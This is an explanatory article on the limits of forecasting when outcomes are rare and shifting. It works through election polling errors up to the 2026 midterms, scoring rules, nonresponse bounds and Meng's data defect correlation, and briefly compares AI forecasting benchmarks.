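# Can greater intelligence overcome sparse and shifting evidence in forecasting?

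## What are sparse and shifting outcomes, and why do they trouble forecasters?

Pollsters underestimated support for Donald Trump in three straight presidential elections, and before the US midterms of November 2026 many had begun adjusting their samples by party or past vote to avoid missing Republicans again, according to the Axios reporter Rothschild (2026) in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*. The midterm polls then erred in the other direction. They showed Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, but the count put the party on course to win by about 14, according to the polling analyst Morris (2026) in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Rothschild raises the possibility that the corrections helped cause the miss, while Morris mostly blames the models pollsters use to estimate who will vote.

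A forecast's *ground truth* is the outcome people check it against, such as a certified vote count. Ground truth is *sparse* when it arrives rarely, which gives forecasters few independent checks to learn from. The process that produces it is *nonstationary* when its rules or biases change over time, which makes old outcomes an imperfect guide to new ones. Either problem is manageable alone. Forecasters will eventually notice a constant bias even with one check every four years, and if they see outcomes every day, a bias that changes monthly does limited harm. National elections are harder to forecast because they have both problems.

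The 2026 result shows how outcomes that are both sparse and shifting can mislead a careful forecaster. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes Marc Novicoff of The Atlantic, who says polls underestimated Trump by about three points in 2016 and again in 2024. A forecaster who corrected for that error would have cut the Democrats' lead in the polls from 9 points to 6 and missed the actual margin of 14 by 8 points, while one who simply believed the polls would have missed by 5.

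### Bias and random error

*Bias* is the part of an error that is consistently in the same direction, while *random error* goes in both directions and tends to cancel out. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a paper on how to combine forecasts, divides forecast error along these lines and suggests removing the bias first, then pooling the forecasts to reduce the random error.

Pooling polls is an easy way to reduce chance error. In a close race, a candidate's share in a simple random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and averaging 25 such polls reduces it to about 0.3 points. But if all 25 polls reached too few voters of the same kind, averaging does not remove the resulting error. The error that all the polls of an event have in common is called *shared error*.

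Forecasters can clearly see a shared polling error in a single election, but they can't tell from that election whether the error will recur. In 2026 Democrats beat their polling averages in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris had counted by mid-November. If each race's error had been an independent coin flip, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 230 elections, so something pushed the polls the same way in most states. That error was a bias within 2026, but it may be one random draw among others across many elections. Morris says it takes a lot of elections to tell bias from random error.

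Company earnings, by contrast, are not sparse, because firms report them every quarter. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of stock analysts' forecasts, describes systematic bias as easy to observe and correct for, unlike other kinds of inaccuracy. Yet it found widespread bias among the analysts, which surprised the researchers. Forecasters can therefore remain biased even when frequent outcomes give them the chance to correct it.

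### Calibration and the Brier score

Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right or wrong. Even when a 70% forecast is correct, the event should fail to happen about three times in ten. One check is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time, the forecaster is miscalibrated.

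A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who lives where it rains on a third of days and forecasts a one-in-three chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasters with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested AI systems on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, allowing them to search only material published before that date. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within one point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a 100-point scale of accuracy, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large.

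The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 70%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 the natural mark of no skill.

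If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the forecaster's own error. It is zero when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best under this rule by reporting their honest estimates. The second term is the same whatever the forecaster says. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. An overconfident forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

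That is the long-run average, however, and when ground truth is sparse, a forecaster has too few outcomes for scores to settle near it. The event happens seven times in ten, and when it does, the overclaimer scores 0.01 against the ideal forecaster's 0.09, so after one election the worse forecaster will usually look like the better one.

### Three sources of forecast error

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster reasons badly, because they lack information, or because of *irreducible error*, the error that would remain for an ideal reasoner with all the information obtainable at the time. Greater intelligence directly reduces mistakes in reasoning. It helps with missing information only indirectly, by helping the forecaster work out what to look for and what it means, and it does not reduce irreducible error.

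In one case from the research logs that Wang and colleagues kept, a model applied an authoritative fact about one coin's production timeline to a different coin. The evidence was sound, so the error was in the model's reasoning. In other cases, models working without search wrongly extended a past trend when a central bank's split vote and published guidance already pointed to a different outcome. Search supplied the information they lacked, and it improved the accuracy of all eight models that had access to it.

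Models that read more pages gained more accuracy from search, and the gain had little to do with how accurate a model was without search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the eight models without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than most of the others. Eight models are a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that an intelligent forecaster gets missing information by making the effort to look for it and having access to it.

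Search is limited by the accuracy of the sources it finds. Published forecasts for one film's opening weekend were all too high, and the models that looked the question up found the same mistaken consensus. Whether the error came from missing information or was irreducible depends on whether anybody could have learned in time that the forecasts were too high, say by surveying filmgoers. The line between the two is often blurred.

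Some outcomes are clearly beyond even the most intelligent forecaster. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, contrast the return of a comet with the roll of a die. Better data and models improve the forecast of the comet's return, but even a perfect forecaster can only give the odds for a fair die. It is hard to say where social events fall between these two cases.

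Sociologists Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, followed up a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict how American children would turn out. One task was to predict school grades at age 15 from 12,942 pieces of survey data gathered by age 9. The best entry explained 19% of the variation. The team interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. The social network of one girl, Lola, mattered a great deal, and the survey could have measured it but hadn't. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. That term he had moved his online schooling to the basement, where he played video games. Nobody could have predicted this from data gathered when he was nine or younger. His mother eventually noticed, and his grades recovered.

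Lundberg and colleagues call the error in both cases "irreducible" because they use the term for whatever the available data cannot settle. Under the narrower definition used here, Lola's case is one of missing information, and only Charles's is irreducible. Their broader definition makes clear that a better method or data on more children can reduce only what they call learning error. Reducing the rest requires changing the task, by measuring new things or asking about a different outcome.

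Irreducible error also depends on how far ahead a forecast is made. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, point out that it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than three elections from now. More broadly, they argue that nobody can know how close today's forecasts are to the limit of predictability, because a failed prediction looks the same whether it was caused by chance or by something unmeasured. Their account assumes that the process being predicted stays the same over time, which they concede may not be true in the real world.

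When the process changes, a forecaster can reason faultlessly from every past election and still be wrong. A polling bias that has shifted since the last vote is best seen as missing information. It depends on who answers surveys and who turns out, and much of that is settled before election day, but the election result that would reveal the bias is not yet available.

### Where truth comes often and where it doesn't

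Fields of forecasting differ enormously in how much of this trouble they have.

| Domain | How often ground truth arrives | How fast the process changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | After every game; a program can play millions against itself | The rules stay fixed |
| Daily weather | Every day, in thousands of places | The physics is constant; the climate drifts over decades |
| Sports | Several times a week in season | Squads and form change within a season |
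| National elections | Every two or four years in the US | Voters, turnout and polling methods change between elections |
| Wars | Irregularly, often years apart | Weapons, alliances and leaders differ from one war to the next |
| Pace of AI progress | Test scores every month; the largest milestones only once | Very fast, and the tests themselves wear out |

The top and bottom of the table differ in how often forecasters can check their predictions, not in complexity. The atmosphere is about as complicated as anything people try to forecast, yet Martin and colleagues describe the recent gains in short-term weather prediction as impressive. A weather forecaster whose predictions run too warm finds out within days. The polling record that Morris uses goes back to 1998 and covers 15 federal elections, while a weather forecaster can check 15 daily forecasts in about two weeks.

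Frequent outcomes don't necessarily make forecasting easy. Sports produce results often, yet *Luck is Hard to Beat* (2017), a study of sports leagues, concludes that the mixture of skill and luck makes prediction feasible but very hard. Roulette is the extreme case, with a result every minute under rules that never change, and even the best possible forecaster loses money. Forecasters can use frequent outcomes to measure their accuracy and correct a bias, but the irreducible error remains.

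Elections are a shifting target partly because pollsters change their methods after each large miss, so the next election tests different methods. In 2016 most polls included too many college graduates, who lean Democratic, and afterwards far more pollsters began to weight their samples by education, as Silver Bulletin's *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* describes. Sources also disagree about the direction of past misses. Brookings' pre-election article *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* said the 2022 polls had, if anything, underestimated Democrats, but in Morris's averages, 2026 was the first year since 2012 in which polls underestimated Democrats overall.

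Forecasters of AI progress are worse off still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, notes that the arrival of AI able to do most economically valuable work at a human level would be a one-time event, so no forecaster has a track record on it. Skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a large tournament, provides some evidence for this worry. It found that participants had underestimated AI progress, especially superforecasters, who were selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments.

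How far can better reasoning make up for outcomes that are rare and come from a changing process? The answer matters for AI because some people expect it to see much further into the future than any person can. The trend line in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, would put AI well past the best human forecasters within a year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom the post quotes, think that people are already close to the limit when they forecast events such as elections, and that most of the remaining error is irreducible.

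## How have election polls gone wrong?

The source of the error in election forecasts determines how much of it is irreducible. Polls are the best place to look for that source, because most election forecasts rely on them and anyone can compare them with the official count.

### How a poll becomes an estimate

A pollster first needs a way to reach voters, called a *sampling frame*, such as a list of registered voters, a set of random phone numbers or a panel of people who have agreed to take surveys online. The pollster then contacts a sample of people from the frame, and some of them answer. *Selection bias*, the error that arises because the people observed differ from those not observed, can occur when the frame leaves people out or when people don't answer. A phone poll misses everyone without a phone, and the people who pick up may have different politics from those who don't.

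So few people now answer polls that any difference between those who answer and those who don't could matter a great deal. In a July 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, a US research organization, 85% of the sampled panel members took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. Pew gave a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance in the selection of the 3,554 respondents, but not for any difference between the 3% who responded and the 97% who didn't.

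Next the pollster *weights* the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, race and education. Suppose half of a poll's respondents are college graduates, but only 35% of voters are. Graduates back the Democrat by 58% to 42%, and everyone else backs the Republican by 56% to 44%. Without weights, the Democrat leads with 51%. If the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each other respondent as 1.3, the Democrat trails with 49%.

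Weighting works only if the non-graduates who answered the poll vote like those who didn't. If 44% of the non-graduates who answered support the Democrat but only 40% of all non-graduates do, the weighted poll still overstates the Democrat's support by 2.6 points.

Finally, most pollsters estimate who will vote. They ask people whether they intend to vote and whether they have voted before, then drop unlikely voters or give them less weight. This *likely-voter model* is itself a forecast, and people are poor judges of their own behavior. In a large 2024 survey used in the course notes *Election Polling*, about 84% of people said they would definitely vote, planned to vote early or had already voted, but only around two-thirds of eligible Americans voted that year. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, says people tend to report what they aspire to do,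 and that midterms make the problem worse because turnout is often lower.

The most famous polling failure came from an unrepresentative mailing list and a low response rate. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1920, mailed about 10 million ballots to people it found largely through phone directories and car registrations. About 2.4 million came back, and they gave the Republican, Alf Landon, 57% of the two-party vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%, so the poll overstated Landon's share by nearly 20 points. A random sample of that size would have had a standard error of about 0.03 points.

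The magazine's mailing lists favored people with phones and cars, which were luxuries in the Depression, but the lists caused only part of the error. The political scientist Peverill Squire later used a 1937 Gallup survey to show that Roosevelt's supporters were also less likely to return the ballot. If everyone who received a ballot had returned it, the magazine would at least have predicted the right winner.

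### How big is the error that polls share?

Modern polls are far more accurate than the *Digest*'s was, but less accurate than their stated margins of error suggest. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014.

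The typical error, measured as a root mean square, was 3.5 points of the two-party vote, about twice what the margin of error implies for a poll of 800 people. Such a poll usually reports a margin of 3.5 points, and the truth should fall within that margin 95% of the time, which implies a typical error of about half that size. The usual 95% intervals contained the result for 88% of presidential polls and about 73% of Senate and governor polls.

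To find out how much of the error the polls of an election had in common, they fitted a statistical model. It treats each poll *i* of election *r* as a draw from a normal distribution with mean *p* and variance *σ*²:

logit(*pᵢ*) = logit(*vᵣ*) + *αᵣ* + *βᵣtᵢ*

*σᵢ*² = *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*nᵢ* + *τᵣ*²

Here *v* is the Republican's actual vote share, *n* is the number of respondents and *t* is the time between the poll and the election. The logit function converts a share into log odds, which keeps the estimates between 0 and 100%. The polls' shared error on election day is *α*, and the *βt* term lets it change steadily during the campaign. In the second line, the first term is ordinary sampling error and *τ*² is extra scatter, for instance from pollsters' different methods. The model can separate the two kinds of error because scatter makes polls disagree with each other, while shared error moves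 them all away from the result in the same direction.

The average shared error, ignoring its direction, was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. Across all the elections, the errors centered near zero, so the polls favored neither party in the long run. Someone who knew this record could have expected a shared error of about 2 points in the next Senate race, but not predicted which party it would favor.

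Errors in different races in the same state were also moderately correlated, at between 0.39 and 0.50, so a governor's race and a Senate race held there on the same day give pollsters less than two independent checks. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suspect that pollsters miss similar groups of people and use similar rules to predict who will vote. Low response rates alone do not seem to determine the size of the error, since the average rate fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012 while the shared error showed no consistent trend.

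These figures are errors in *vote share*. News reports usually give errors in the *margin*, the gap between the two candidates, and those are about twice as large. A poll that overstates one candidate's share of the two-party vote by 2 points understates the other's by 2, so it gets the margin wrong by 4. The shared error in Senate races was thus about 4.2 points in the margin. From here on, errors are in the margin unless otherwise noted.

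A poll may differ from the election result because opinion changed after it was taken, not because the poll was wrong. In *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2021) separate the two with a model in which a candidate's support drifts a little from day to day. Each poll measures that support with noise and possibly bias, and only the election reveals it directly, so the model works backwards from the result. They concluded that earlier estimates overstated the size of polling bias by about 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races. Most of the error shared across polls remains after this adjustment.

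### Misses and corrections from 2012 to 2024

The table's figures up to 2024 come from *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. The 2026 figures are from Morris.

| Election | Average error in the margin | Party underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.0 points in national polls, 1.9 in state polls | Democrats |
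| 2016 | 1.0 in national polls, 3.3 in state polls | Republicans |
| 2018 | 0.1 across all contests | Republicans |
| 2020 | 3.7 in national polls, 4.0 in state polls | Republicans |
| 2022 | 0.6 across all contests | Democrats |
| 2024 | 2.5 in national polls, 2.6 in state polls | Republicans |
| 2026 | About 5 in the national House vote, 3.3 in Senate races | Democrats |

Polls underestimated Republicans in three presidential elections in a row, but the midterms in between did not follow that pattern. The average error was almost zero in 2018 and slightly favored Republicans in 2022. The 2022 error was small enough that a different selection of polls could reverse its direction, which may be why Morris's averages show polls favoring Democrats that year. Three consecutive presidential misses in the same direction are unusual. AAPOR found that polls have underestimated each party about equally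 often since modern polling began in the 1930s.

In 2012 the polls underestimated Barack Obama. Gallup did particularly badly, with a final poll that put Mitt Romney a point ahead in an election that Obama won by about four. The following year, Gallup attributed its error to several of its procedures, including its likely-voter model and the way it represented regions and racial groups, and revised them. A forecaster who concluded from 2012 that polls underestimate Democrats would have made a worse presidential forecast in 2016.

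The national polls were close to the result in 2016, but the state polls overstated Hillary Clinton's position. The usual explanations are that many samples had too many college graduates and that voters who made up their minds in the last week favored Trump. The day before the vote, The New York Times gave Clinton an 85% chance of winning. As Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but because the polls erred in the same direction across the key swing states, that was enough for him to carry nearly all of them.

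Pollsters then adopted education weights, and the small error in 2018 suggested that the problem was solved, but in 2020 the national polls had their largest error in 40 years. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022), AAPOR's review led by the political scientist Josh Clinton, found that 92% of the state polls that disclosed their weighting had adjusted for education. The review used a slightly different set of polls from the one behind the table and found errors of 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 in the states. The errors in each candidate's vote share were smaller. The polls put Trump 3.3 points too low and Joe Biden 1.0 point too high.

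The task force ruled out several explanations. Late deciders were too few to matter and split evenly. Trump and Biden supporters who told pollsters they would vote did so at the same rate, which counts against a turnout error among respondents. People also didn't seem to be hiding their support for Trump, since the error appeared in online polls as well as live interviews and was larger in Senate and governor races, where Trump wasn't a candidate.

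That left nonresponse as the main suspected cause. Trump had told his supporters that polls were fake, and the most enthusiastic of them may have refused to take part. If so, the Republicans who did answer were more favorable to Biden than Republicans in general, and giving their answers more weight would not have fixed the poll.

Clinton and colleagues tested this by reweighting polls until they reproduced the actual result, which required assuming that Trump had done much better in 2016 among the people in the polls than he really had. This could mean that the 2020 electorate contained more of his former voters than pollsters assumed, or that the former Trump voters who answered polls were more likely to have left him than those who didn't answer. The task force could not tell which, and it could not rule out errors involving new voters. It wrote that conclusively identifying the cause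 "appears to be impossible with the available data", because nobody knows how the people who did not respond had voted.

Once the votes are counted, pollsters know how large their error was, but several different mistakes could have produced an error of that size, and each needs a different fix.

Pollsters still had to choose a fix, and many began weighting by party or by *recalled vote*, which means asking people how they voted last time and adjusting the sample to match the last result. Global Strategy Group, a Democratic polling firm, examined nearly 30,000 interviews and concluded that nonresponse was the main cause of the 2020 error. In June 2021 it began weighting by recalled presidential vote. The firm's *Improving Polling Accuracy in 2025 and Beyond* (2025) credits its changes with success in the 2022 midterms. That success is weak evidence for the new weights, because polls in general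 also did well in the 2018 midterms, before the 2020 error prompted any changes.

Keeter and Kennedy (2026) report in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* that almost 70% of national polls used weights of this kind by 2024. They say the practice has made polls modestly more accurate. Ignoring direction, the average error of state presidential polls in 2024 was the smallest since 1944, but almost all of that error still favored the Democrats.

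AAPOR found that the 2024 polls reached too few Republicans in Republican-leaning areas and overstated Democratic support among Hispanic voters. The polls also underestimated the share of voters who had sat out 2020, a group that leaned Republican. Most pollsters assumed that turnout would follow the 2020 pattern, but it rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden. How people say they voted in the last election is a powerful predictor because most people vote the same way twice, but pollsters can't make full use of it without knowing which of those people will vote again.

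The 2024 polls also agreed with each other unusually well. AAPOR found no evidence that pollsters had adjusted their numbers to match their competitors', as some observers suspected, and thought the wider use of political weights had reduced the spread. Agreement between polls is therefore less reassuring than it looks. When most pollsters weight their samples to the same past election, their results will be closer together even if that election is a poor guide to the next one.

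### What went wrong in 2026?

The 2026 polling error was large, but its rank depends on the measure. Polls missed the national House vote by 5 points. Morris calculates that Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points across the national vote and individual races, compared with a usual miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. He ranks 2026 as the fourth-worst year in that period, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Rothschild calls the miss bigger than the one in 2016, based on an early count that had Democrats winning the House vote by 13 points when polls had them winning by 8.9. The two rankings are compatible because the national polls were good in 2016 and the state polls were bad.

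Pew found much the same pattern as Morris in its first count of 27 Senate and governor races, according to the local news report *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026). Democrats beat their polling averages by about 4 points on average, and by at least 2 points in 23 of the races. Morris's count of 18 out of 22 is not directly comparable because it covers only Senate races and includes smaller errors.

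Some individual misses were much larger. According to *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026), the polling average for the Texas Senate race had the Democrat, James Talarico, ahead by 2.6 points, and early returns had him winning by 12.1. In South Carolina's Senate race, the average had the Republican ahead by 2.6 points, but the Democrat won by about 4.

Morris thinks most high-quality polls reached the right people but wrongly predicted which of them would vote. His own poll weighted all adults so that their recalled 2024 votes matched the result, a Trump win of 1.5 points. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favored Kamala Harris by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in 2026, found that they had favored Harris by about 5 points. Morris's definite voters also preferred Democrats for the House by 15.2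 points, close to the projected result of 14.

Pollsters who took people at their word about voting would have done well in 2026. Some models instead rely on whether people voted in the past, because people exaggerate their intention to vote. The models that relied most on past voting appear to have done worst in 2026, and correcting for the exaggeration seems to have caused more error than the exaggeration itself.

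Nonresponse could explain the error if Democrats, or voters who were moving towards them, were less likely to answer polls. This is hard to believe of Democrats as a whole, because *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys before the election. But a poll might still have included the right number of people who voted for Trump in 2024 and too few of those who had since turned against him.

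Morris acknowledges that comparing recalled votes cannot rule this out, so he checks for it separately. In his final poll, 9% of Trump voters who said they would definitely vote backed Democrats for the House, compared with 7% in The Voter Poll. If Trump voters who switched to Democrats had been avoiding his poll, its figure should have been lower than The Voter Poll's. But The Voter Poll is also a survey, and people who refuse all surveys are missing from both. He also relies mainly on one pollster's data, and other pollsters may have reached worse samples.

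Recalled-vote weights could have caused an error even if the sample was perfect. Suppose a pollster surveys a representative group of 100 people who voted in 2024, 50 for Trump and 50 for Harris. Five of the Trump voters are now unhappy with him and say they didn't vote. The pollster sees 45 Trump voters, assumes that some are missing and gives each of the 45 a ninth more weight. Those 45 are still willing to say they voted for him, so the extra weight makes the poll too Republican.

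Before the election, Nuttycombe and Foley estimated in *Total Recall Bias* that this effect was making polls understate Democratic support by about 2 points, or 1 point on a more cautious estimate. It could explain part of the 5-point national miss, but not most of it. Morris's data suggest that it had little effect on his own poll, because the definite voters in that poll were slightly too Democratic.

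Even when people report their past vote accurately, a poll that matches the last electorate can misrepresent the next one. In polls of Virginia's 2025 race for governor, the recalled vote matched the state's 2024 result on average. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate that the people who turned out in 2025 had favored Harris by about 6 points more than the state did in 2024.

Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, traces the polling error to particular groups of voters. Polls that published figures by age showed Democrats about 20 points ahead among people under 30, while a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters put the lead at 41. He attributes half of the national error to this gap, which is consistent with people under 30 casting about 12% of the votes, a plausible share for a midterm. He thinks most of the rest came from underestimating the swing to Democrats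 among minority voters.

However, figures for single groups are weak evidence. In 2024 AAPOR found that polls with nearly identical overall results gave widely different margins for particular groups, especially Hispanic voters. Kellner's gap among the young may have arisen because pollsters recruited an unrepresentative sample of young people, or because they recruited a representative one and then discounted many young Democrats who had seldom voted before.

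The turnout explanation has the best direct evidence so far, though errors from weighting by recalled vote may also have contributed. Pew considered it too early to establish the cause, and pollsters may never fully separate the possible causes, just as they couldn't after 2020. They still have to decide what to change before the 2028 presidential election. Relaxing their turnout models to fit a midterm in which many Trump voters stayed home could lead them to underestimate Republicans again if those voters return.

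## Can reasoning alone detect a selection bias?

Analysts still can't settle why the polls missed in 2020 or 2026, even though they have much the same data. A more intelligent analyst might notice something that others have overlooked. But sometimes two different explanations would have produced exactly the same data, so the data can't show which is right.

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it, and *unidentified* otherwise. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formalizing the idea in 1949. Koopmans separated the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, from the uncertainty that would remain even with infinitely many observations.

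Support for a candidate among people who answer polls is identified, because a pollster can measure it as precisely as they like by calling more people. Support among all voters is unidentified unless the pollster knows something about the people who don't answer, because calling more people also produces more refusals.

### Two worlds with the same poll

Suppose a pollster contacts a random sample of voters in a race between two candidates. Only 5% respond, and 52% of those back a particular candidate. Here are two worlds in which that could happen:

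| | She is winning | She is losing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who respond | 5% | 5% |
| Her support among respondents | 52% | 52% |
| Her support among everyone else | 52% | 48% |
| Her true support | 52% | 48.2% |

The true figure in the right-hand column is 0.05 × 52% + 0.95 × 48% = 48.2%.

Everything the pollster can observe is the same in both worlds. The age, education and region of respondents and nonrespondents could also be the same in both, with the 4-point gap appearing inside every group. Weighting the sample by these traits would then not reduce the gap.

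A forecaster has the same information in both worlds, so they have to give the same estimate in both. The true values are 3.8 points apart, so any estimate is off by at least 1.9 points in one of the worlds. The best estimate, 50.1%, is off by 1.9 points in both. An error in her vote share doubles in the margin, so the margin is off by at least 3.8 points. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two worlds still add up to at least 3.8 points of vote share.

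A forecast of who will win has the same problem. A forecaster who gives her a probability *q* of winning gets a Brier score of (1 − *q*)² if she wins and *q*² if she loses. The worse of the two is always at least 0.25, which is the score a forecaster with no skill gets by always answering 50%.

The argument holds for a poll of any size and for any forecaster, however intelligent, because it doesn't depend on how the forecaster thinks. But it only covers forecasters who have no information beyond this poll, and it doesn't show that the two worlds are equally plausible. A forecaster with good outside reasons to think that nonrespondents are like respondents will usually do better than the worst case.

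### What can the poll prove by itself?

A forecaster who assumes nothing about nonrespondents can still calculate a range for the candidate's support. If none of them supports her, her true support is 0.05 × 52% = 2.6%. If all of them do, it is 2.6% + 95% = 97.6%. These are *worst-case bounds*, which Manski developed for missing data in the late 1980s. Their width always equals the share of people who don't respond, here 95 points, and a bigger sample doesn't narrow them.

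To narrow the range, the forecaster has to assume something. Suppose her support among nonrespondents differs from her support among respondents by at most *d* points in either direction. Her true support then lies within 0.95*d* points of 52%:

- If *d* is 10, the range is 42.5% to 61.5%.
- If *d* is 4, it is 48.2% to 55.8%.
- If *d* is 1, it is 51.05% to 52.95%.

The forecaster can be sure that the candidate is ahead only if *d* is below about 2.1. A gap of that size would put the margin off by 4 points, which was the average error of state polls in 2020. To call this race from the poll alone, the forecaster therefore has to assume that nonresponse distorts it less than it may have distorted the 2020 polls.

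Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, did the same exercise with a real poll. In the summer of 2024, The New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Donald Trump had 54.4% of the support for the two main candidates, with a conventional margin of error of about 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski replaced that margin with one that also covers the worst nonresponse error possible under a given assumption:

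| Assumption about nonrespondents | Estimate of Trump's support |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them back Trump | 50.1%, plus or minus 19.7 points |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points |

Every row uses the same poll answers with a different assumption, and the assumption in the last row turns Trump's lead into a narrow deficit. Dominitz and Manski also show that weighting by age, race or schooling doesn't narrow the range unless the pollster knows something about how nonrespondents in those groups vote.

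Bounds like these show how much of a forecast comes from knowledge outside the poll. Nobody believes 98.6% of voters might back the same candidate, but people know this from past elections and the rest of their experience, not from the poll. Many statisticians still find such bounds useless. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because the results were often so conservative.

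Bounds can also be narrow. *Bounding MrP* (2026) applies them to estimates of local opinion that combine a survey with census figures. The census figures lack detail about how traits such as age and education combine in each area, but the available totals leave little room for error. The bounds were narrow both for Swiss referendums and for American opinion on same-sex marriage. A poll with a response rate of 1% or 5% leaves much more room for error, because nearly all the answers are missing.

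### How a tiny correlation can ruin a huge sample

Bounds describe the worst case. An identity in the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) is the best tool for working out how much selection it takes to produce an error of a given size.

Two numbers describe each person in the population. *G* is 1 if the person supports the candidate and 0 if not. *R* is 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not. The average of *R* over the population is *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample.

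The product *RG* is 1 only for supporters who are in the sample, so support within the sample is the average of *RG* divided by *f*. Subtracting true support gives the error:

error = (average of *RG* − *f* × average of *G*) / *f*

The top of this fraction is the covariance of *R* and *G*. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and since *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* leaves

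error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *G* and *ρ* is the correlation between supporting the candidate and being in the sample. Meng calls *ρ* the *data defect correlation*. The identity is pure algebra and holds for any sample, however the pollster collected it, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

In the world where the candidate is losing, *f* is 0.05 if the pollster contacts every voter. That makes √((1 − *f*)/*f*) about 4.36, and *σ* is about 0.5. The poll overstates her support by 3.8 points, so *ρ* must be about 0.017. A correlation that small is enough to put the losing candidate ahead in the poll, although most researchers would consider it negligible.

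Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has the same value of *R*. If they could, they could subtract the error and recover the truth, which the example of the two worlds shows is impossible. Pollsters can calculate *ρ* once the votes are counted.

Meng did this for the 2016 election. He guessed roughly that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign had together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If half of all voters support Trump, but his supporters answer at a rate of 0.95% and everyone else at 1.05%, then *ρ* is about −0.005 and the combined poll shows Trump at 47.5%.

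A useful way to express the damage is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information as the data in hand. In a simple random sample of *n* people from a large population, the average squared error is *σ*²/*n*. Setting that equal to the squared error in Meng's identity gives

effective sample size ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*)*ρ*²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²) ≈ 400

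So 2.3 million answers are about as informative as 400 from a random sample. The margin of error should be about 5 points, but someone who treats the 2.3 million as a random sample will calculate it as 0.06. Doubling the size of the poll without changing *ρ* would raise the effective sample size only to about 800, while halving *ρ* would raise it to 1,600.

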